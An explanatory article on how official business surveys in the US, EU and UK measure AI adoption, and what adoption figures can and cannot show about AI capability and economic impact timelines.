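# AI Adoption Statistics as Evidence About AI Timelines

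## What do workplace adoption figures have to do with AI timelines?

AI adoption statistics measure how many firms and workers use artificial intelligence, how much they use it and what they use it for. They come from national statistical offices' surveys of businesses, economists' and polling companies' surveys of workers and executives, and technology companies' own billing and usage records. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability or have some level of effect on the world. A low share of firms using AI may be a reason to doubt that the technology will transform anything soon, and a fast-rising share may be a reason to expect that it will, depending on what is being forecast and what the statistic counts.

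### Capability timelines and impact timelines

Many of these forecasts concern transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could be a surveillance, weapons or other AI technology that drives one itself. Or it could be able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition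 would quite likely meet the rough one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that most people who encountered the term imagined something much smaller than was meant, and charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to correct them. The change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The threshold is still unclear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares earlier definitions, calls it far from obvious what change on that scale would amount to in practice.

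Later writers have tried to make it more concrete. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The last two are effects, and they might come years after the first, which is an ability. Some of the disagreement between forecasters surely comes from their dating different things. Ord's median date is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

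A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do some defined range of work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one on 10 November 2026, titled *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It places that milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both predictions are about what AI can do, so they could come true before any employer outside the AI industry had reorganised its workplace.

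An impact timeline is a forecast of when AI will have changed the economy or society by some defined amount. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected a large set of these for the United States between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, the respondents were 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, and 38 forecasters with a strong record of accuracy. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, a little above the usual official and private baselines of 1.7–2.0%.

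The researchers then asked about a world in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the economists' forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5% a year, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55%. The researchers had told respondents to treat the scenario as a description of what AI could do, and to allow for regulation, social norms and integration problems that might delay its use. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts concerned the economic effects of highly capable AI rather than the pace of AI progress.

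So a short capability timeline is compatible with a long impact timeline, and some people hold both. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, expects very fast technical progress but a slower spread through the economy than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The diffusion gap is the time between AI being able to do a range of work and AI doing a large share of it. Adoption statistics are the most direct measurements available of what happens during that gap.

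### From a trained model to higher output

Economists who study new technology separate invention, innovation and diffusion. The computer scientist Narayanan applies this split to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. Invention produces methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy, including the changes in work that make the products productive to use. Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals try the products, and adaptation, when people and organisations change what they do in response.

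Suppose an AI company trains a model that can find unusual clauses in a long document. That alone changes nothing at a law firm that reviews contracts, because the firm also needs software that opens its files, keeps clients' documents separate and shows which clause each answer is based on. A software company builds that product, and one junior lawyer tries it. Some months later the whole team runs every contract through it, but the lawyers still read every page, so the firm saves little time. The firm handles more contracts with the same staff only after the partners change the procedure so that software does the first reading, juniors check only the clauses it picks out, and the firm charges a fixed fee instead of billing by the hour.

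The chain can stall at any of these points, and different statistics measure different links.

| Link | Statistic | What the statistic leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Benchmarks (scores on fixed tests) | Whether a product built on the model helps with a real job |
| Product | Uplift studies (the same work with and without the tool) | Whether people outside the study use it |
| First use | Yes-or-no questions to firms or workers; records of firms paying for AI | How often, and for how much of the work |
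| Regular use | Questions about hours and tasks; usage indices | Whether the time saved became extra output |
| Reorganised work | Questions about changed tasks and staffing; payroll and job-posting data | Whether AI caused the change |
| Higher output | Productivity and GDP figures | How much of the rise AI accounts for |

A usage index is a statistic built from AI companies' records of conversations with, or calls to, their models. These records show in detail what people ask for, but each company has records only for its own customers.

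The gap between the top two rows is wider than it may seem. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. In the lower rows, it is hard to tell which effects are due to AI. Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, that the main US household survey of employment has no question about AI. Researchers instead sort occupations by how much of their work AI could in principle do, and check whether the more exposed ones are shrinking. But something else may explain the pattern, such as a move to working from home in the same occupations. Asking firms directly works only for a while, because a firm that has used AI for years, and has bought equipment and retrained staff around it, can no longer tell which change had which effect.

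Most of the figures that newspapers call "the AI adoption rate" belong in the row for first use. Adoption means that a firm or worker uses AI enough to meet the source's threshold. These thresholds vary widely, and Goldschlag found estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%. Even a well-designed question can miss users, because some workers do not know that their specialised software contains AI.

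### How many users, and how much use

Economists distinguish between the extensive margin, which is how many firms or workers use AI at all, and the intensive margin, which is how much they use it, how often and for how many tasks. A yes-or-no question about AI use measures only the extensive margin.

Suppose an economy has twelve firms of equal size. One firm does half of its work with AI. At another, a single employee occasionally asks a chatbot to reword an email. The other ten don't use AI. If a survey asked each firm whether it uses AI, two would truthfully say yes, so the adoption rate would be 17%, but only about 4% of all work would be done with AI. If one employee at each of the other ten firms also began using a chatbot to reword an occasional email, adoption would rise to 100% and the share of work done with AI would stay at about 4%. If instead the second firm moved half of its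 work to AI, adoption would stay at 17% and the share of work would double to about 8%.

The two margins multiply. For firms of equal size,

share of work done with AI = share of firms using AI × average share of work done with AI at those firms.

At the start of the example, that is 17% × 25%, or about 4%. After the ten newcomers arrive, it is 100% × 4%. The average depth of use among adopters fell from 25% to 4% even though no firm cut back, so any statistic about "the typical AI user" should be treated with caution while the number of users is growing quickly. When firms differ in size, the formula must weight each firm by the work it does.

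The two margins are far apart in real data. Narayanan compares an early estimate that 40% of US adults were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) with an estimate that it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The matching gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. Both usage figures are now old, and one is a share of people while the other is a share of hours. The contrast still shows that many people can use a technology while using it for little of their working time.

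Forecasts of AI's economic impact depend mainly on the share of work that AI does. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, starts from the share of cognitive work that AI automates and derives GDP, wages and unemployment from it. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the results in terms of all tasks in the US economy. If AI is used for 4% of tasks by 2030, GDP that year is 1.6% larger than it would have been without AI. At 12% of tasks it is 8.3% larger, and at nearly a third it is 32% larger. Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely.

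The middle figure of 12% could result from 24% of workers using AI for half their tasks, or from 60% using it for a fifth of them. Two countries could therefore report very different adoption rates even if workers used AI for the same share of tasks overall.

### Three ways adoption could bear on timelines

Adoption may be evidence of what AI can do. Employers have good reason to pay for a tool that does real work well and cheaply, so their spending provides information that benchmark scores don't. The AI Futures Project already bases its forecasts partly on such evidence. Its earlier method for dating an "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers, relied on the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, but nobody could say what length corresponded to that milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead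 (2026) therefore added two measures from actual use: AI revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. For the speed-up, they estimate how long the gain over unaided work takes to double, then extend that trend to the level an automated coder would provide.

Conversely, low use could mean that the ability is missing, but a firm might also leave a capable tool unused because of cost, legal risk, habit or not knowing that the tool exists.

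The pace of adoption may also speed up AI progress or hold it back. Sales help pay for chips and research. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, links investment, automation and growth to the computing power and algorithms that go into AI. Real-world use also provides experience. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation. He cites self-driving cars, which took decades.

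But the AI use that most directly speeds up AI research happens inside a few AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A business survey that gives every firm equal weight would count Anthropic once, the same as a small shop with a chatbot subscription. Slow adoption in the wider economy also slows capability gains if revenue and field experience limit progress. But if research inside the laboratories matters more, capability could advance quickly while the national adoption rate barely changes.

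Finally, adoption may be part of what "transformative" means. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that the term refers to an AI system's effects on the world, whereas terms such as "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do. By this definition, an AI system that nobody uses is not transformative, however capable it is, so some form of adoption is part of what forecasters are trying to date. Ordinary workplaces need not be the adopters, since a handful of laboratories could use AI to develop the decisive technology. By contrast, under the clause about jobs in Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI qualifies as soon as it can do the work at a competitive cost, and adoption figures are only evidence of whether it can.

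Muehlhauser adds another possible date, after AI gains the ability to have a transformative impact but before that impact occurs. Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within the next few decades, but it did not necessarily expect the impact itself to have happened by then. Similarly, the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to occur. A forecaster who means the locked-in date can, without contradiction, predict transformative AI for a year in which most firms still make little use of it.

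## How does the US government measure AI use by firms, and what has it found?

The main official US source on AI use by firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau sends to employer businesses every two weeks. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of these businesses had used AI, according to Census files reproduced by the health care consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figure was 3.7% when the Bureau added AI to the survey in September 2023. The Bureau has changed the question twice since then, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth.

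### Who answers

Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every 12 weeks, four or five times in all. The survey leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and public administration, among others. Answering is voluntary. It takes about nine minutes, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

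Most businesses don't answer the survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported an average response rate of about 16% in the first months that the survey included questions about AI. By the winter of 2025–26 the rate was around 10%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which still left about 117,000 respondents over 12 weeks.

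The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains how the Bureau adjusts for businesses that don't reply. It weights the respondents to match the full panel, first by state and size of business and then by sector and size. If small construction firms rarely reply, the survey gives more weight to the few that do. The weights cannot correct for a difference in AI use between a construction firm that replies and a similar one that doesn't. In an extreme case where AI users were twice as likely to reply as otherwise similar firms, a true rate of 14% would be measured as 25%. If they were half as likely to reply, a measured 25% would mean a true rate of 40%. Nothing suggests a bias on that scale, and a bias that stayed the same from wave to wave would not change the direction of the trend. But the published standard errors do not cover this kind of error.

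Random error is smaller. Each wave drew about 20,000 responses in late 2025, according to a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. In a simple random sample of that size, a rate of 20% would have a 90% margin of error of about half a percentage point either way, though the weighting probably widens it. The panels also seem to differ. The national rate dipped in the two weeks to 8 February 2026 and again in the two weeks to 3 May, and the same panel answered both times. Averaging six consecutive waves, which include each panel once, is therefore safer than relying on a single release.

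The Bureau does not give large businesses a higher chance of selection, and it counts each firm once regardless of size. The headline figure is a firm-weighted rate, so it mostly describes small businesses. By Allen's figures, about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more are 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workers. An employment-weighted rate is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI, whether or not those workers use it. The working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports an employment-weighted rate of 32% in the winter of 2025–26, when the firm-weighted rate was 18%.

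### Two years of asking about production

From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The question gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, and businesses could answer yes, no or "do not know". The Bureau deliberately made the question narrow and did not mean to count firms whose staff had a chatbot draft their emails. Bonney and colleagues also expected the survey to miss firms whose only AI was embedded in systems or services they bought.

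The rate was 3.8% in the first results, which Breaux and Dinlersoz (2023) described in *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*. It reached 5.4% by the end of February 2024 and then barely changed for half a year. According to Allen, it rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, over the year to September 2025, which implies an increase from about 5.7% to 9.6%. Most of the growth under the original question therefore came in the question's second year, well after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

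The Bureau had earlier measured AI use through its Annual Business Survey. In the 2018 round, it surveyed about 850,000 firms on their use of five technologies, including machine vision and automated-guided vehicles, without mentioning AI. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them. In the 2019 round, it surveyed about 300,000 firms and asked about AI by name, with a definition. It found that 3.2% of firms, employing 12.6% of workers, used AI in 2016–18. Researchers analyzing these surveys excluded firms that answered "do not know". Bonney and colleagues recalculated the BTOS figure for February 2024 in the same way and got 6.0%, nearly double the earlier rate. That is a modest rise given that generative AI arrived in between, although the two surveys also differ in other ways.

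In the early BTOS data, AI use was highest among firms with at least 250 employees (7.2%), followed by firms with one to four employees (5.5%), and lower at every size in between. The Annual Business Survey had not shown this pattern. Age may partly explain the smallest firms' high rate, since young firms are often small and used AI more (7.1% in the youngest group, 2.8% in the oldest). Rates varied much more by sector, from 1.4% in both construction and agriculture to 18.1% in information, which includes software and publishing.

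### The new question of November 2025

A federal shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. When collection resumed on 17 November, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions", with the same examples as before. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) puts the rate under the old question at about 10% by late 2025. The rate in the first wave under the new question was 17.3%.

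This is a series break, a change in a survey's question or method that makes earlier and later figures not comparable. At the previous year's pace, adoption would have risen by only about 0.6 points between the last wave with the old wording and the first with the new wording, so the change in wording accounts for nearly all of the jump.

Multiplying the old figures by about 1.8 would not repair the series, because the size of the jump depended on the kind of firm. Allen calculated a jump of 10.6 points in professional services, an increase of 47%, and 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159%. These figures imply that professional services went from about 23% to 33% and manufacturing from under 5% to about 12%. A manufacturer may well use AI in its marketing department but not on the production line, while a consultancy's product is often text or analysis that its staff make with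 AI. The share also rose more among large firms than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% did so by February 2026. Large firms have more departments, and under the new question a firm can answer yes if any one of them uses AI.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Bureau economist involved with the survey opposed the change because the Bureau would have to start over and lose the trend from 2023 to 2025. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, supported the new wording, arguing that AI used in hiring or accounting matters to a business too. The new question is surely closer to what most people mean when they ask whether a firm uses AI. But the economist's objection was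 reasonable, particularly for anyone using the survey to judge how fast adoption is growing. Use in production had been growing by 68% a year when the Bureau stopped asking about it, and the later waves cannot show whether that growth continued.

### Faster growth in 2026

Under the broader question, the rate rose from 17.3% in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. Those 24 waves make up four full rounds of the six panels, and averaging the waves in each round gives steadier figures.

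| Two-week periods ending | Average share of firms using AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 8 February to 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | +1.0 |
| 3 May to 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | +1.9 |
| 26 July to 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | +2.5 |

Growth sped up with each round. The last round was the first to use a new annual sample, which could have shifted the measured rate. But the rate rose only from 21.5% to 21.8% at the changeover, then another 2.8 points within the new sample.

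Small firms probably account for much of the acceleration. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. At that point, fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees were using AI. Their rate was 23.3% in Willison's average of the six survey waves ending in early October. Because these firms are more than half of the total, a change of a few percentage points among them moves the national rate more than any change at large companies could.

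The large companies are still far ahead. In the same average, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI and 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. The rate then falls to 21.1% for firms with five to nine employees before the slight upturn among the very smallest. (A widely shared chart of September 2025 had appeared to show use at large firms going down.)

Information, professional services and finance had the highest rates of AI use in the winter of 2025–26, though finance had ranked only sixth two years earlier. In the wave that the Bureau collected up to 3 May 2026, 39.7% of firms in information used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, around 14% in retail and 19.8% nationally. Neither information nor finance had changed significantly since December. In health care and social assistance, the rate was 27.6% in early October, three points above the national rate, but Kent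 Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Very large firms in information, professional services and finance had the highest rates of all, at 50–60% in the winter of 2025–26. Even in this group, at least four in ten firms did not report using AI in any business function over two weeks, though a single use would have counted.

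### What firms expected to happen

The Bureau also asks each business whether it expects to use AI in the next six months. Comparing the answers with later survey waves shows how well firms predict their own adoption.

| When firms answered | Share expecting to use AI | Share using AI about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| February 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
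| Late 2025 | over 20% | just over 21% |
| Spring 2026 | about 22% | 24.6% |

The first two expectations come from Bonney and colleagues' 2024 paper, and the third comes from Allen. The fourth comparison comes from a study by two economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which the technology news site TechInformed reported. The last compares the figure in the 2026 Census summary with the figure from the early October wave.

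Firms at first expected too much and most recently expected slightly too little. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a study by Highfill and Samuels, found a similar learning curve in the data to mid-2026, with adoption running behind expectations, then briefly ahead of them, then close to them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that expectations were, on average, within 2 percentage points of actual use. That margin is less impressive for the early period, when 2 points was more than a third of all use. In February 2024, a forecast of no change would have missed by 0.3 points, while firms missed by 0.9. By late 2025, a no-change forecast would have missed by about 3 points and firms by about 1, so the question about expected use has become more useful as growth has picked up. Accuracy still varied greatly between industries. Finance and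 professional services, two of the heaviest users, underestimated their own growth into the second quarter of 2026.

The national totals can also be accurate even when individual firms' predictions are wrong. In the 2023–24 data, 14.5% of the firms then using AI did not expect to be using it six months later, and another 17.6% didn't know. Of the firms that expected to be using it by then, only about half were already users. A steady rise in the national rate may therefore hide many firms trying AI and giving it up. Outsiders can't see how many, because the Bureau publishes shares of firms rather than individual firms' histories.

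### "Super Intelligence"

The second break came with the collection that began on 19 October 2026. The question still covers use in any business function, but it now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued in September.

The examples also differ. Those the Bureau had announced in 2025 were mostly techniques, such as machine learning and natural language processing. The new ones are uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. An office manager who has never thought of anything at work as natural language processing may well recognise one of these uses. The new examples could therefore raise the number of yes answers while the unfamiliar name lowers it.

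In the first wave with the new wording, for the two weeks to 18 October, 24.2% of firms answered yes, down from 24.6% in the previous wave. The next figure was 25.0%. The decrease followed months of fairly steady increases, but consecutive waves survey different panels, so it is better to compare each panel with its own answers 12 weeks earlier, when the question still said AI. The first panel rose 2.4 points from 21.8%, and the second rose 2.6 points from 22.4%. Both increases are almost the same as the 2.5 points between the previous two rounds, so there is no sign yet that the new wording has changed the share of firms answering yes. Two waves are too few to rule out an effect of half a point, or two effects that cancel out. The Bureau would have to put the old and new questions to random halves of the same panel to isolate the effect of the name.

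The change is clearer in the share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology. That share was 13.9% after the renaming, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which added that nobody had established a link to the new name. Allen puts the share at 10–11% in late 2025, and the 2024 paper's figures imply about the same for early 2024, so it held steady through the first rewording. The new name is therefore a plausible cause of the increase, but this comparison cannot distinguish its effect from a gradual rise during 2026.

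The Bureau keeps "don't know" answers in the denominator, which lowers the headline rate. If a quarter of firms say yes and 13.9% don't know, the rate among firms with a definite answer is 29%. In 2023–24, firms that didn't know whether they used AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for AI users and 19 for non-users. Those that didn't know but expected to be using AI within six months averaged 150. When the Bureau tested the questions before launch, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans. If more large firms now answer "don't know", the survey will lack a definite answer for a larger share of workers than of firms.

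## What do official business surveys in other countries find?

In 2025, 20.0% of enterprises in the European Union with 10 or more employees used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. The figures come from the EU survey of how enterprises use information and communication technology. National statistical offices run the survey using a common design, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, publishes the results.

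### One survey for the whole EU

The EU survey lists eight AI technologies and counts a firm as a user if it uses at least one of them for any business purpose. A manufacturer that uses AI only to write job adverts therefore counts. It would also count under the current US question, but not under the one the Census Bureau asked until autumn 2025. A larger difference is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, which make up most of the firms in the US figure.

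Even the most common of the eight technologies, analysing written language, was used by only 11.8% of firms in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

The EU average hardly moved between 2021 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out in between. It then rose by 5.4 percentage points in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025. Relative to the previous year, growth slowed from 67% to 48%.

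| Share of firms with 10+ employees using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15.2% | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| Sweden | 10.4% | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| EU average | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Bulgaria | 3.6% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Poland | 3.7% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Romania | 1.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The 2025 country figures come from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), the 2024 figures from EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*, and most of the 2023 figures from TechRound. Sweden's 2023 rate is its 2024 rate minus the increase Eurostat reported.

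Countries with low adoption can appear to be catching up when rates are compared as ratios, even as they fall further behind in percentage points. Denmark's rate was ten times Romania's in 2023 and eight times in 2025, but the gap between them grew from 14 points to 37. Cyprus more than tripled its rate between 2021 and 2025 but fell further behind the EU average in points.

Eurostat published the 2025 results on 11 December 2025 (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*, 2025), so they describe firms as they were a year or more ago. The agency's key-results report for 2026 still gives 20%, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest by the Italian telecoms company TIM. With growth of six points a year, the true rate in late 2026 is probably well above 20%.

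Large firms use AI far more than small ones. In Ireland, where the overall rate of 20.2% almost matches the EU average, the Central Statistics Office found that 17.2% of small firms, 28.6% of medium firms and 57.7% of large firms used AI in 2025. (In EU statistics, a small firm has 10 to 49 employees and a large one has at least 250.) The overall rate is only three percentage points above the rate for small firms because most firms are small.

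### The UK survey of October 2026

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of businesses in early 2025 and repeated it a year later. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the second wave's results on 29 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*. Interviewers reached 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026, and researchers then held in-depth interviews with 50 of them. The survey found that 32% of businesses were using at least one AI technology, double the 16% a year earlier, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

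DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, the report on the 2025 wave, explains what the survey counts. It covered private businesses with at least five employees and left out health, education and public administration. Interviewers named five kinds of technology:

- natural language processing and text generation
- computer vision and image generation
- machine learning
- hardware related to AI
- "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own

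Firms that were only piloting one of these counted as users. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, so the survey misses AI that employees use without telling anyone.

Interviewers called 38,983 businesses in 2025, and only 9% completed the survey, about the same as the recent response rate for the BTOS. But the British researchers took a sensible precaution against attracting mainly AI users. In early tests, some firms without AI thought the survey didn't apply to them because the introduction mentioned AI. The researchers rewrote the introduction to refer to advances in technology generally, and more firms then seemed to find the survey relevant.

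The headline figures for 2025 and 2026 look broadly comparable, though some of the questions about effects do not. Both surveys interviewed about 3,500 businesses by telephone in the first months of the year and covered the same topics. With samples of this size, random error is one or two points in each year, so chance cannot explain a rise of 16 points. The 2026 results use ten industry groups and the 2025 results used nine, but splitting "finance and real estate" in two would explain the difference, and the 2026 figures do report them separately.

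The rise is still surprising given firms' stated plans. In 2025, 5% of businesses were planning to adopt AI at some point, many of them not within a year. If all of them had adopted it and no firm had stopped using it, use would have reached 21%. About 11 points of the increase must therefore have come from firms that had no plans, or from a change in what respondents recognised as AI. The share of businesses calling AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%, according to an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company, quoted by Ingham. In Britain, at least, a low share of firms planning to adopt AI was a poor reason to expect slow adoption, though American firms' expectations over six months have been much more accurate.

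The increase was broad across industries. In information and communication, use rose from 43% to 61%. Finance and real estate had a combined rate of 21% in 2025, and a year later the rate was 39% in finance and 45% in real estate. Most of this was simple use of text tools. Among firms using AI or planning to, 81% named administration as an area of use, 71% named marketing, and 66% named IT.

### What British adopters reported

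Adoption doubled, but only 14% of businesses in the 2026 survey considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. 24% of adopters reported lower costs, 9% reported higher costs and 64% reported no immediate effect on costs.

Half of adopters reported that AI had raised productivity overall, down from 56% in 2025, and they described the gain as modest. With roughly 700 adopters in the first sample and perhaps 1,100 in the second, a six-point fall is only just outside the range of random error. A fall is also to be expected when many new firms start using a technology. If the firms that already used AI in 2025 still reported gains at the old rate, a rate of 44% among the newcomers would bring the average down to 50%. Because there were twice as many adopters, the share of all businesses reporting a productivity gain rose from about 9% to 16%.

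The cost savings figures for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable, so they don't show a fall. In 2025, 34% of adopters reported lower production or operating costs, but they did so by choosing any number of effects from a list. The 24% figure for 2026 comes from a breakdown into lower, higher and unchanged costs.

The 2025 survey measured productivity in both ways, which shows how much the format can matter. When interviewers read out the list, 75% of adopters chose improved productivity. Only 56% of the same firms gave an increase when asked by what percentage productivity had changed, and 35% reported no change. If cost savings shrank in the same proportion, 34% would become about 25%, almost exactly the 2026 figure. This calculation is rough, but it leaves little reason to think savings became rarer.

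All these effects are based on what managers believe. Several firms told DSIT's interviewers in 2025 that they had no formal measure linking AI to revenue or productivity. That year, 77% of adopters reported no change in revenue since they began using AI, and 12% reported a rise.

In 2026, the obstacles firms named mostly concerned people and money. Limited skills or understanding was a barrier for 67% of adopters and 78% of those planning to adopt, while 65% of non-adopters cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. Spending will probably grow anyway, since 65% of firms using or planning to use AI expected larger AI budgets.

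### The statistics office's own figures

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces Britain's official economic statistics, asks about AI in a voluntary fortnightly business survey. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses*, published in July 2026, reported that use among firms with 10 or more employees rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. The June rate was 28% for firms with fewer than 10 employees and 49% for those with at least 250. The June survey had 38,637 responses, a much larger sample than the government survey's, and a response rate of 26.7%.

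The ONS lists specific AI technologies and counts a firm as an AI user if it reports using any of them. In June 2026, the most common were large language models, used by 18% of firms with 10 or more employees, followed by visual content creation (16%) and data processing with machine learning (12%). Many more firms use AI than in 2023, but the average adopter uses only slightly more of the listed technologies, 1.6 compared with 1.4.

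In December 2025, 25% of all firms in the ONS sample were using AI, according to the UK government's adoption plan for the digital sector. The government's interviewers began their second round of calls just after that.

| British survey | When firms answered | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, first wave | February to May 2025 | 5 or more employees | 16% |
| ONS | December 2025 | All firms sampled | 25% |
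| Government survey, second wave | January to April 2026 | Second wave of the DSIT survey | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | 10 or more employees | 35% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Fewer than 10 employees | 28% |

The DSIT and ONS surveys agree fairly well about the level in 2026. The 32% in DSIT's second wave falls between the ONS rates for firms below and above 10 employees, as it should if that wave kept the five-employee cut-off. The ONS figures are from a few months later, which would make them slightly higher. The ONS also leaves out finance and agriculture but includes private schools and health care, while DSIT does the opposite. The December figure of 25% seems to be lower mainly because it includes the very smallest firms.

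The ONS and DSIT surveys agree less well about growth. The ONS describes a steady increase since late 2023, and a smooth line between its first and last figures gives 21–25% for firms with 10 or more employees in March 2025 and 32–33% a year later. Adoption therefore rose by between a third and a half on the ONS figures, but doubled in the DSIT survey. DSIT's 2025 figure may have been a little low. Removing firms with five to nine employees, using the survey's published weights, raises it only from 16% to about 18%. The ONS has a larger sample and many more points in time, so its slower growth rate is safer to use in a forecast.

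### Which rankings hold up

Rankings within the EU survey are the most reliable, because firms in every country answer about the same technologies in the same year, with the same size cut-off. Denmark came first in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Romania came last each time, with Poland and Bulgaria just above it. The places just below Denmark changed more. Luxembourg was third in 2023 and Belgium in 2024, but neither was in the top three in 2025, and Sweden rose to second place a year after recording 10.4% adoption. Small differences in rank mean little. Bulgaria and Poland, for example, have swapped places since 2023 while staying within a percentage point of each other.

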